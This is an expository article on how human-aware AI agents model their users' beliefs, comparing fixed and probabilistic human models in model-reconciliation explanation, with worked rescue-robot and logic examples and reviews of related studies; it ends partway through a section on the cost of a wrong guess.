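# Fixed and probabilistic models of the user in human-aware AI agents

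## What it means for an agent to model its user

A human-aware AI agent is a robot or software system that keeps a representation of what the people around it believe and uses it to plan its actions and decide what to explain. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) relate this to what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to other people. That ability includes recognizing mistaken beliefs, which *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes as useful when a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world. Much of the research comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions to reach a goal.

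The case for modelling a user's beliefs starts from how people explain things to each other. A physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague because the two start from different knowledge. An agent that explains every decision in the same way to everyone ignores such differences.

### The robot and the commander

In the standard example, a robot moves through a building damaged in a disaster while a human commander directs the rescue from outside. Both start with the same blueprint. The robot finds that collapsed walls have opened some passages and rubble has blocked others, so it updates its map, but the commander's map stays the same.

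The robot now has to survey a distant room. The route the commander expects it to take is blocked by rubble, and its most efficient route runs through a passage that the commander thinks is closed, so to the commander the robot seems to be heading for a dead end.

The robot could send the commander every change it has found, but in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati warn against giving too much information to someone who has a whole operation to run. In the version that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, the robot only needs to tell the commander that the passage is open. Once the commander accepts that, the robot's route is also the best one on the commander's map, even though the map still has other errors. This is model reconciliation, in which an agent explains a decision by telling the user the differences between their two models that make the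 decision make sense. The short message works only if the robot is right about which mistake the commander is making.

### Three models

A model here is a description of a task that is complete enough to plan with. It covers the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes, and costs. In the rescue scene the models differ only in the map, but they could differ in any part. For example, the robot might have lost the use of an arm, or its goal might have changed.

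The agent model is the robot's representation of the task. The robot treats this model as true when it explains itself, although its map can also be wrong. The commander has a model of the task too, which covers the building and what the commander can do in it, and uses it to decide how to act. The commander also has separate beliefs about the robot's model, including which map the robot is using, what it can lift, and what it is trying to achieve.

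Explanations depend on that last picture, the commander's picture of the robot. People find behaviour puzzling when it does not fit what they expect of whoever is acting, and the commander's expectations of the robot come from this picture. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) make the same point in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, within a larger scheme of six types of model.

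The commander has two models, one of the building and one of what the robot believes about it. In the simple scene both contain the same mistake, but they can differ. Suppose a firefighter has told the commander that the passage is open, but the commander assumes that the robot still has the old blueprint. The commander is right about the building but is still surprised by the robot's route. The useful message is that the robot has a newer map. Or suppose the commander thinks the passage is closed and knows that the robot's map shows it open. The commander then expects the robot's route but thinks it is a blunder. An agent that considered only the commander's model of it would find nothing to explain, and the commander might well order it to stop. The larger scheme covers this case because it includes each party's beliefs about the true task and lets one party correct the other's.

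The distinction also limits what an agent can learn by watching people. Records of people's behavior give information about their own models of the task but, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, do not generally reveal what those people expect of a robot, unless they assume that the robot has the same model as they do.

An agent cannot inspect its user's beliefs directly, so it relies on a human model, which is its estimate of what the user believes about the task and about the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues first use separate symbols for the commander's actual picture of the robot and the robot's approximation of that picture. They then use one symbol for both, reasoning that the robot has access only to the approximation. This is a reasonable way to simplify the notation, but it means the equations can no longer represent an error in the estimate.

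An agent's model of its user need not contain everything the user believes. People are also selective when they attribute beliefs to others. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) had 41 participants watch a player search boxes for keys, then rank statements about the player's beliefs by how naturally they described those beliefs. The rankings correlated only weakly with how probable each statement was given the player's behaviour (0.36), but much more strongly with how far the belief was a cause of that behaviour (0.81). An agent presumably has a similar reason to focus on the beliefs that determine whether its plan looks sensible to the user.

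### Fixed and probabilistic human models

Two statements about the rescue scene are "the passage is open" (A) and "if the passage is open, the best route runs through it" (B).

A fixed human model, also called deterministic, marks each statement as believed or not and treats the result as known. The robot might record that the commander accepts B and rejects A, and plan its explanations around that. A probabilistic human model spreads probability over several such records, for example like this:

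| Statement A | Statement B | Probability that this is the commander's view |
|---|---|---|
| rejects | accepts | 0.6 |
| rejects | does not accept | 0.1 |
| accepts | accepts | 0.2 |
| accepts | does not accept | 0.1 |

The fixed model is the special case in which the first row has probability 1. The number of rows grows quickly. In a richer version of the scene, Sreedharan and colleagues leave the robot unsure about four yes-or-no points: two about paths, one about whether the robot can use its hands, and one about whether clearing rubble requires them. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible human models.

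*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) defines a possible world as an assignment of true or false to every basic statement. If the basic statements are *a*, "the passage is open", and *b*, "the best route runs through it", there are four possible worlds. A knowledge base is a set of statements taken as believed, and it excludes every world in which any of them is false. A further statement follows from the knowledge base, or is entailed by it, if it is true in all the remaining worlds.

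In this example, *b* is the explanandum, the statement to be explained. The robot's knowledge base contains *a* and "if *a* then *b*". Only one world is consistent with both statements, and *b* is true in it, so the robot's knowledge base entails *b*. The commander's knowledge base contains "not *a*" and "if *a* then *b*". Two worlds are consistent with these, and *b* is true in one and false in the other, so the commander's knowledge base entails neither *b* nor "not *b*". If "not *a*" were replaced with *a*, the commander's knowledge base would also entail *b*.

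Failing to accept a statement is therefore weaker than rejecting it, so the table separates them. Planning models often omit this distinction by convention. In the notation of Sreedharan and colleagues, any fact missing from a state's description counts as false.

A probabilistic model gives each world a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. A belief base is a knowledge base whose statements carry weights, from which these probabilities follow. It can hold two contradictory statements at once, with one more probable than the other.

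The last two terms concern learning. A prior is a probability distribution before a piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. In the table, the robot's prior probability that the commander thinks the passage is closed is 0.7. Suppose the commander then asks why the robot did not go the other way, and that commanders who think the passage is closed would ask this nine times in ten, while those who think it is open would ask it twice in ten. The robot's posterior probability that the commander thinks the passage is closed is then (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.91.

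### What "probabilistic" can describe

A probability of one half in the robot's model of the commander may describe the robot's uncertainty about what the commander believes. For example, the robot may not know whether a radio message about the passage reached the commander. The commander is sure that the passage is open if the message arrived, and sure that it is closed if it did not.

The number may instead describe the user's own degree of confidence. For example, the commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the passage is open because the message arrived garbled, and the robot knows exactly how confident the commander is. Or the number may describe randomness in the user's choices. For example, the commander is certain that the passage is closed, and the robot knows this, but the commander is busy and objects to only half of the moves that look wrong.

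The robot should act differently in each case. If it does not know whether the message arrived, it can find out by asking one question. If the commander is undecided, asking won't help, but a camera image of the passage would. If the commander is busy, the robot should not treat silence as agreement.

One model from cognitive science keeps all of this apart. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, showed participants a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes and asked them to rate sentences about the player's beliefs. In the model built to predict those ratings, an observer has a probability distribution over the player's possible belief states. Each belief state is in turn a distribution over where the keys might be. With one key, three boxes and three equal portions of probability to hand out,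 for instance, there are ten belief states, from certainty about one box to a third on each. The player's choices then add randomness of their own. Given belief *b* and goal *g*, the player takes action *a* with probability

P(*a* | *b*, *g*) ∝ exp(−β Q(*b*, *a*)),

where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal by starting with *a*. The number β sets how strictly the player keeps to the cheapest option; at zero, the choice is pure chance. The usual name for this rule is Boltzmann rationality.

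In one of their examples, the player walks away from box 1 and looks into box 3. The observer raises its probability that the player initially expected the key to be in box 3, and that probability stays high after the box turns out to be empty. The observer's probability that the player now thinks box 1 is more likely than box 2 to hold the key first falls, then rises when the player passes box 2 on the way back to box 1. The observer is updating its estimate of the player's beliefs while the player is updating those beliefs, and a single probability that the key is in box 3 could not represent both.

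A yes-or-no record of beliefs leaves out how confident the person is. The same model counts the player as believing a statement if the player gives it a probability of at least 0.75, a threshold that Ying and colleagues fitted to human judgments. A fixed model may therefore list someone as believing that the passage is open when they have real doubts about it.

Noisy choices and unknown beliefs are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Models based on Boltzmann rationality usually treat each departure from the best action as independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw, 2022) argues that such models fail when people deviate in the same way repeatedly, and proposes a distribution over whole policies, meaning rules that link a person's choices over time. If a commander never objects to anything on the upper floors, for example, the robot can treat this habit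 as an unknown to learn about rather than as noise.

Work on explanation often uses one distribution for two of these purposes. Vasileiou and colleagues make the human model probabilistic because the agent has only an approximation of the user's beliefs and because people hold beliefs with varying certainty. A single belief base therefore represents both the agent's uncertainty about the user and the user's own uncertainty.

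*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a method for updating a human model during a conversation. The method keeps a distribution over "possible human models" and updates it using the user's own ratings of how likely each argument is to be true. In the paper's worked example, a user gives an argument a confidence of 0.6, the method converts this to 0.67, and the two models (out of eight) in which the argument holds share that 0.67. The distribution therefore reflects the user's uncertainty about the argument more than the agent's uncertainty about what the user believes, since the user has just reported their confidence.

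The trouble comes partly from the word "model", which logicians also use for a possible world. The eight "models" in the example are worlds, in which every statement is either true or false, while a real user may have no opinion on some statements. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, separates the user's trust in the agent's arguments from the user's confidence in their own, but both still describe the user's mind. The merger probably does little harm if the agent only has to rank what the user is likely to accept, as in Tang and colleagues' tests, but it would matter to a robot choosing between asking a question and taking a camera image.

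### The dispute over the fixed model

Research on model reconciliation began with a fixed model of the user. According to Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, the original 2017 work assumed that the agent knew the user's mental model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) contrasts that method with one from 2018 that produces explanations for several potential user models when the exact one is unknown.

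Some research on agents that carry out users' requests makes a cruder assumption. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, notes that existing systems ask clarifying questions and infer what the user wants, but often implicitly treat the user as a reliable source of information about the task. Users' beliefs may be wrong or out of date. In the rescue scene, such an agent would be like a robot that takes its map from the commander.

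Tang and colleagues criticize the fixed model most directly. They say that most work on argumentation-based explanation, in which an agent and a user exchange arguments for and against a claim, gives the agent a "static, deterministic model of the human user". They grant that having a model in advance has advantages, but worry that it can lead to "significant misalignments", meaning that the agent may base its decisions or explanations on an inaccurate or incomplete understanding of the person.

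A user model is static if the agent never updates it, and deterministic if it commits to a single description of the user. Making the model probabilistic fixes only the second problem. An agent could revise a deterministic model after every remark, or keep a detailed probability distribution that it never updates. The method of Tang and colleagues uses a probabilistic model and also updates it. Every method they compare it with is probabilistic too, so their results do not measure how much worse a deterministic model would have performed.

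## The case for assuming one known human model

The fixed human model entered this research as an improvement on having no human model. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected to planners that justify a plan purely in terms of their own model, a kind of explanation they called a "soliloquy". It works for an engineer who is debugging the planner and knows its model thoroughly, but it fails for most other people, because the plan looks wrong to them given their own beliefs, and a proof that it is best under the planner's beliefs doesn't address theirs.

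One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. A single action, tucking, does both. Suppose a user thinks that the robot can drive in any posture and that tucking affects only the arm. To carry a block across a room, the robot picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down, and this user thinks the tucking is a waste of time. If the user steers the robot and skips the tucking, the robot may topple. Telling this user that the four-step plan is the shortest one that works would not help, because the user can see a three-step plan that also seems to work.

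The formal version compares costs. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M. This is the sum of the costs of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in that model, and infinity if it does not. Let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. With R for the agent model and H for the human model, the robot's plan needs explaining when

C(π, R) = C*(R) but C(π, H) > C*(H).

An explanation is a set of edits to the human model. Each edit either adds one element of the agent model or removes one that the agent model lacks, so the agent never tells the user anything it believes to be false. Without this rule, the same method could produce white lies. In the 2017 definition, an update counts as an explanation if it brings the plan closer to optimal. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tightened this by requiring the plan π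 to be optimal in the edited model Ĥ, so that its cost C(π, Ĥ) equals the minimum C*(Ĥ).

Even when the user simply thought the plan impossible, showing that it is possible is not enough if the user also believes in a shortcut that does not exist. Requiring the plan to be optimal covers every alternative at once, so the agent does not have to guess which one the user has in mind. If the user names an alternative, the agent only has to show that its plan is better than that one.

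### The shortest explanation and the shortest one that lasts

In the Fetch example the two models differ in three places. The user does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking also lowers the torso. If every action costs the same, the robot's plan looks like this to the user after each possible message:

| What the robot tells the user | How the four-step plan then looks |
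|---|---|
| nothing | one step too long |
| moving requires a tucked arm | best |
| moving requires a lowered torso | does not work |
| tucking also lowers the torso | one step too long |
| moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | does not work |
| moving requires a tucked arm; tucking also lowers the torso | best |
| moving requires a lowered torso; tucking also lowers the torso | best (tied) |
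| all three | best |

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of edits to the human model that makes the plan optimal in that model. Here it is one sentence, "moving requires a tucked arm".

That sentence may no longer be enough once the user learns more. Suppose the user later reads in a manual that the torso has to be down as well. The user still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so they now expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, and the plan seems to be missing a step. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of edits after which the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the user goes on to learn. The table contains two, each with two edits, and both include the fact that tucking lowers the torso. The one that Chakraborti and colleagues give leaves out the requirement that the arm be tucked, so a minimally monotonic explanation need not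 contain the minimally complete one, though it can never be shorter.

Whether a complete explanation should leave other differences between the agent's and user's models unmentioned depends on how long the two will work together. Chakraborti and colleagues compare such an explanation to teaching Newtonian physics in high school and relativity in college. It works for the current problem, but facts the user learns later may invalidate it.

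To find a minimally complete explanation, their program searches through models, starting from the human model and making one edit toward the agent model at each step. For each model, it finds the lowest-cost plan and compares that plan's cost with the cost of the robot's plan. It uses A* search to try smaller sets of edits before larger ones, so the first model in which the costs match gives the shortest explanation. It also prioritizes edits to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user would currently prefer, because editing any other action leaves both costs unchanged.

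The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the agent model and undoes edits to find the largest set of differences the robot can safely leave unmentioned. Once undoing some set of edits spoils the plan, the program can ignore every larger set that contains it.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on three standard planning domains, with four problems in each. They made the human models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model.

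| Domain | Differences between models | Edits, minimally complete | Edits, minimally monotonic | Seconds, minimally complete | Seconds, minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the robot could leave out most of what it knew. In Logistics it had to report nearly everything, so an agent that knows the user's model exactly may still need to give a long explanation. How much the agent can omit depends on how many of the differences between its model and the user's affect the plan.

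Search time is also a concern. In a separate BlocksWorld test, finding a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and 48 to 6,850 seconds when they differed in ten. A faster variant replaces the optimality test with quicker checks, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something to a later one. On two of the Logistics problems, it returned three edits where the shortest complete explanation has five, so its edits cannot have made the plan optimal for the user.

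### Statements to add and statements to withdraw

Planning models are only one way to write down what a user believes. In the logical version that Vasileiou and colleagues use, the agent and the user each have a knowledge base, and the explanandum is any statement φ that follows from the agent's knowledge base but not from the user's. An explanation is a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩. The first part contains statements from the agent's knowledge base for the user to add, and the second contains statements from the user's own knowledge base for the user to give up. After both changes φ has to follow:

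(KB_user ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻ ⊨ φ.

Their example extends the one about the open passage. The agent's knowledge base is {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c} and the user's is {¬a, ¬a ∨ b}. The formula ¬a ∨ b ("not a, or b") means "if a then b". The statement to be explained (the explanandum) is b.

The obstacle is again the user's belief in ¬a. The answer is ⟨{a}, {¬a}⟩, which adds a and removes ¬a, leaving the user with {a, ¬a ∨ b} and hence b. If the user only gave up ¬a, they would have no view on a and no reason to conclude b. Adding a while keeping ¬a would leave them with a contradiction. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including "not b", so the definition only counts what follows from consistent knowledge bases. The agent's third statement, ¬a ∨ c, is new to the user but is not needed to conclude b, so the agent leaves it out.

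The planning version has the same two kinds of edit. The logical version adds a retraction that the agent states openly as part of the explanation, and well-developed tools for finding the smallest one.

### The hitting-set algorithm

For larger knowledge bases, Vasileiou and colleagues use an algorithm from *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020). If a knowledge base entails a statement, anyone who accepts the whole knowledge base but denies the statement contradicts themselves. The algorithm therefore looks for the smallest set of the agent's statements that would make it contradictory for the user to deny the explanandum.

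Their small case uses five statements, which fit the rescue scene if *a* stands for "the robot has to use the passage", *b* for "the corridor is clear", *c* for "the corridor camera shows daylight", and *d* for "the corridor door is open". The agent believes:

1. The corridor is clear or the robot has to use the passage (a ∨ b).
2. If the corridor is clear, the camera shows daylight (¬b ∨ c).
3. The camera shows no daylight (¬c).
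4. If the corridor is clear, the door is open (¬b ∨ d).
5. The door is not open (¬d).

The commander believes that the corridor is clear and that the camera shows no daylight. The statement to be explained, *a*, is that the robot has to use the passage.

The agent first compares the two knowledge bases and finds that they conflict, because statements 2 and 3 imply that the corridor is not clear and the commander thinks it is. The algorithm sets the commander's belief aside for now. Otherwise, the search might find a set of statements that merely contradicts it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so that set would wrongly count as an argument for *a*. This leaves only "the camera shows no daylight" in the commander's working knowledge base.

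The agent now needs the notion of a correction set. This is a minimal set of the agent's statements that would have to go before someone could consistently deny *a*. A successful explanation must contain at least one statement from every correction set, since otherwise the commander could accept the whole explanation and still deny *a*. A set that contains at least one member of each is called a hitting set. Listing all the correction sets in advance could take far too long, so the algorithm discovers them one at a time:

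| Round | Candidate explanation | Can the commander still deny *a*? | New correction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | yes | {1} |
| 2 | {1} | yes, if the corridor is clear | {2, 4} |
| 3 | {1, 4} | yes, if the corridor is clear and the door is open | {2, 5} |
| 4 | {1, 2} | no | |

Each candidate is a smallest set that shares at least one member with every correction set found so far. In round 3 the algorithm could have picked {1, 2}, which also has two members, but it happened to pick {1, 4} and needed another round. The argument succeeds in round 4. The commander knows that the camera shows no daylight, so by statement 2 the corridor is not clear, and by statement 1 the robot has to use the passage.

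Finally, the algorithm returns to the belief it set aside, "The corridor is clear." This belief contradicts the new conclusion, so the commander has to give it up. The full explanation adds statements 1 and 2 and retracts *b*.

The agent has two independent reasons for thinking that the corridor is blocked, one about the camera and one about the door. Each takes three statements to explain in full. The camera argument is shorter for this commander, at two statements, only because the commander already knows what the camera shows. An agent that relied only on its own knowledge base would have no basis for choosing between the two arguments. The two-statement version works only if the agent is right about what the commander has seen.

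The 2020 version deleted the clashing belief from the agent's copy of the user's knowledge base but did not list it as something for the user to give up. It repeated the user's own beliefs where the argument relied on them, so in this case it would have returned statements 1, 2 and 3 and counted only the first two as new. The later version makes clearer what the user has to give up, whereas a commander given only the argument would have to work out which old belief is wrong.

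### What the method assumes

Vasileiou and colleagues list three assumptions that usually hold, often without anyone stating them:

1. The agent model is correct.
2. The agent has access to the human model.
3. Both models are deterministic.

They defend the first by arguing that an agent can only explain a decision from its own point of view. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue more modestly that the agent's model may be wrong about the world, but the agent can only explain what it believes, and correcting it would take a longer dialogue in which the user can object. This seems right about explanation, but it doesn't make the agent's plan any safer.

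The second assumption is weaker than it sounds, since the human model is only an estimate. As Sreedharan and colleagues put it, nobody has a planning language inside their head. The human model is a copy of the agent's own planning problem with some parts changed. The agent uses it to predict what the user expects, which doesn't require an accurate description of how the user thinks.

The planning version also assumes, though the list omits it, that the user reasons as well as the planner does and can find the optimal plan in any model. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by accepting plans whose cost is within some margin of the optimal plan's.

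The strongest argument for a known, deterministic human model is that an agent can't explain anything without assuming something about the listener. An agent that delivers a soliloquy in effect assumes that the user already shares its model. If it lists every difference between the two models, it assumes that the user has time for all of them and won't be confused by the irrelevant ones. A specific guess about the user at least gives the agent a reason to include one fact and leave out another. In the BlocksWorld and Rover tests, this reduced the explanations from ten differences to three or fewer.

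Explanations are also easier to compute with a single known human model. Finding the smallest explanation is still hard even with one known knowledge base, and computer scientists generally expect this class of problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. But each round of the hitting-set algorithm needs only a yes-or-no consistency test, which modern solvers do well. If the human model is a probability distribution, the agent must also compute how probable statements are by adding up weights over possible worlds. In the planning version, having several candidate models also adds computation. When Sreedharan and colleagues searched separately for each candidate, the search took 11 seconds for two candidates and 936 seconds for sixteen, although they also describe a method that avoids much of this repetition.

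In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a robot would have to learn the human model, but assumed it was available so that they could focus on generating explanations. That assumption is reasonable for a first paper. Vasileiou and colleagues add that an agent can approximate the model from past interactions and that, in the worst case, the model can be empty.

An empty human model is less cautious than it sounds, because it still commits the agent to the claim that the user has no belief that conflicts with its explanation. The agent has to give its whole argument, which makes the explanation longer, but it has nothing to retract, since a retraction has to come from the user's knowledge base. In the example with {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c}, the agent would say "a, and if a then b" and never address the user's belief in ¬a.

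The better defence is that the agent can approximate the human model from past interactions, though this depends on the setting. Rescue teams start from a shared blueprint, so the robot knows the commander's initial map and only has to track what the commander has learned since. An agent meeting a stranger has no such starting point. By 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues themselves described knowing the human model as "hard to achieve in practice", and presented it as a first step before methods that handle uncertainty. On that reading, the fixed model is a component of those later methods, because a method that finds the right explanation for one known user also helps an agent choose among several possible users.

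### Testing the explanations on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran two experiments in a mock version of the rescue scene. They reported them in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical study that reuses the main title of the 2017 paper.

In the first study, participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map, the plan and a teammate's faulty map, and had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by marking changes on the faulty map. The researchers kept data from 22 participants. The 12 who had no further instructions mostly gave every difference between the maps, while the 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

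People can produce the kind of explanation that the algorithm computes, but in this experiment they did so mainly when they had to be brief. The researchers had expected participants to leave out irrelevant details without prompting. They suggest that this mostly didn't happen because the full lists were short enough that nobody minded them. The task also steered participants toward explanations that fit the theory by asking them to mark map changes. Many still added written comments, some comparing the plan's cost with that of an alternative. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

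In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. Each worked through 12 maps, knowing that the robot's map might differ from the one on the screen. For each map they saw a plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could also ask for an explanation or pass. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for an incorrect one, lost 5 for an explanation, and lost nothing for passing. They also believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although no plan was impossible. Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

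On six of the maps, the plan was the robot's best. Participants who asked for an explanation on these maps received one of three kinds at random: all the differences between the maps, the minimally complete explanation, or a partial explanation that showed the plan would work but not always that it was optimal. On the other maps, the plan could instead be one that made sense on the participant's own map. Participants who asked for explanations mostly judged the plans correctly. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

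This is decent evidence that people can use such explanations. It does not test whether an agent can know its user's model, because the participant's map is that model and the software that wrote the explanations had an exact copy. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only known models. They argue that the results are still valid because later methods for uncertain models produce the same type of explanation and differ only in how they estimate what the user believes. That argument holds for the format of the explanation but gives little indication of how often a real agent would choose the right content.

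The analysis also favours participants who fit the assumption. Sreedharan and colleagues say they focused on participants in the same experiments who asked for explanations, because the others might have been using a different model from the one on the screen. This is a sensible way to test whether explanations work when the model is right, but it excludes the cases in which the model may have been wrong.

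Some of the results bear indirectly on the assumption. When the plan was already optimal on a participant's own map, so that the theory predicted no need for an explanation, participants still asked for one about a third of the time. When the plan was suboptimal on their map, about 40% of the time they did not ask. Asking took 5 points off the score, and a right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by about 7 percentage points. The researchers attributed the missing requests mainly to the limits of people's reasoning and to limits in the theory, and the extra ones partly to the caution that the scoring encouraged. In both cases, an exact copy of a person's map was not enough to predict what that person would find puzzling.

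The experiments also do not show how much people gain from model reconciliation over the practice it was meant to replace, because no group received a soliloquy, an explanation that ignored the participant's map.

### How common the assumption is

Model reconciliation has spread well beyond the first planning examples. Sreedharan and colleagues describe its use in an IBM smart room, where an embodied assistant explained what it could see and hear, and in a tutoring system at Arizona State University. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses it to explain to users why some planning problems have no solution, in systems that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities such as a water level.

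*Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) reviewed papers from four major AI conferences between 2020 and 2023, starting with 312 and keeping 46 that involved some form of human modelling. The great majority modelled what people know. Far fewer modelled how well people reason or which concepts they use, and the reviewers found a clear lack of work on what people believe about the agent, the beliefs that model reconciliation tries to correct.

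Most of the 46 papers that Tulli and colleagues reviewed had no explicit representation of a person's beliefs. They instead built in fixed assumptions, for example that people pursue goals in conversation or plan individually. Tulli and colleagues regard this as limiting but effective in the situations the papers considered. Most of the explicit models came from research on explanation, where model reconciliation was a popular method. Two of the review's three authors helped develop model reconciliation, and its search terms included "human", "aware" and "plan", which may have made that method more prominent in the sample. The review supports the claim that fixed assumptions about people are widespread, but it does not report how many papers used a known, deterministic human model and how many used a probabilistic one.

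*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on systems that adapt to people, chosen from 124 candidates. Only 10 of the 50 model uncertainty about the human, and most of those rely on coarse traits, self-reports, or how heavily people depend on the system. Methods for representing an AI system's uncertainty about its own predictions are much more developed.

The 40 systems do not all assume one known human model. The review covers trust, delegation and group discussion as well as beliefs, and some of the systems have no model of the person at all. The reviewers also chose works to cover the range of mechanisms rather than to represent the field, so 20% is not an estimate for human-AI research as a whole. A more relevant count for the defence of the fixed model is that only 11 of the 50 works observe people beyond a single episode. Most of the works therefore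 could not have shown whether an agent can build a good approximation of its user from past interactions.

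## How a wrong human model spoils an explanation

An agent with the wrong human model can still say only true things. The model determines which true things the agent says, so a mistake in it leads to a badly chosen explanation. The agent may leave out a step that the user lacks, repeat what the user already knows, correct a belief the user never held, or leave a false belief in place. (Mistakes about what users want, rather than what they believe, can lead to the wrong action altogether.)

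### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the robot tells the commander that the passage is open, assuming the commander knows that it leads to the distant room. If the commander doesn't know where the passage leads, the message explains nothing, even though it is true.

*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin et al., 2026) measured something similar in conversations between nine large language models and simulated users. Each simulated user had a set of concepts to learn, some of which depended on others, and a record of how well it knew each one. When the language models talked to novices, 37% of the concepts they explained depended on others that the novice had not grasped. Another 28% were explained when the novice was already overloaded. Only 11% of the explained concepts improved the novice's understanding.

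Advanced users had the opposite problem, because they already knew 89% of what the assistants explained to them. A commander would be in the same position if the robot reported the open passage after a firefighter had already done so. The 89% figure probably overstates the problem, since these users had almost nothing left to learn and a good answer often has to mention familiar things. The simulation is only a rough guide to real people. When Lee and colleagues compared it with 705 sessions involving human users, its results matched theirs on which of two assistants or teaching styles did better in about 73% of the clear-cut comparisons. Because the assistants were general-purpose language models, the results show how common such mismatches are but not how often a fixed human model causes them.

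Repeating what a user already knows may make an explanation less persuasive, as well as wasting a few seconds. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had a chatbot argue against each participant's most strongly held financial misconception. When the arguments matched the participant's financial sophistication, belief in the misconception fell by 54 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Arguments pitched well below that level reduced it by about 29 points less, and participants found them less convincing and the chatbot less competent. Arguments pitched well above it worked about as well as matched ones.

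Giving people an argument that is too simple is not quite the same as repeating a fact, but both assume that people know less than they do. Uneven exclusions also weaken the comparison between the groups. The researchers' rules removed 56% of the matched group but only 20% of the group that got the simpler arguments, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways.

The robot might instead tell the commander, "You're wrong that the passage is closed," when the commander had no view on the matter. In the logical version of model reconciliation this is harmless, since removing a statement from a knowledge base that doesn't contain it changes nothing. But Sreedharan and colleagues warn that asking people to drop an assumption they never made can annoy them and reduce their trust in the robot.

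One result seems to contradict the claim that a wrong model of the user spoils an explanation. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) describes a test in which AI mathematics tutors were deliberately given the wrong label for a student's misconception. Language models acting as judges gave these tutors an average success rate of 77.7% over 530 dialogues, compared with 74.1% for tutors given the correct label. The paper leaves several interpretations open. The tutors may have ignored the label and worked from the student's answer, in which case they never tried to correct a misconception the student didn't have.

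An agent can also overlook a false belief because the user's behaviour looks right. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and a tutor that looks only at the answer will conclude that the student understands fractions. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) studies this failure in AI tutors. It notes that most recent work tries to identify the misconception behind a wrong answer, which leaves out misconceptions that lead to right ones.

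A chatbot that leaves a false belief unchallenged can strengthen it. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, some participants discussed their misconception with a chatbot that had no instruction to correct it. Afterwards, 27.6% of them had moved at least five points further toward the misconception, compared with 10.8% of people who had done an unrelated task. The chatbot had detected the belief, since participants had already stated and explained it, but did not challenge it. This may be because the underlying model, GPT-4o, gave inconsistent verdicts on several of the misconceptions when the researchers asked about them directly.

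An explanation can be pitched at the wrong level even when the human model is right. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 had the right description of its readers, but some explanations it wrote for high-school or graduate readers struck people as elementary-school level. This was more common for questions that resembled those on a Reddit forum for simplified explanations.

### What a wrong guess costs

The earlier example with *a* and *b* shows when such mistakes matter. The agent wants the user to conclude *b*, and it knows both *a* and the rule "if *a* then *b*" (¬a ∨ b). It is sure that the user believes "not *a*" but unsure whether the user knows the rule. With probability *p* the user's knowledge base is only {¬a}, and with probability 1 − *p* it is {¬a, ¬a ∨ b}. The example assumes that the user accepts whatever the agent says and gives up "not *a*" on hearing *a*.

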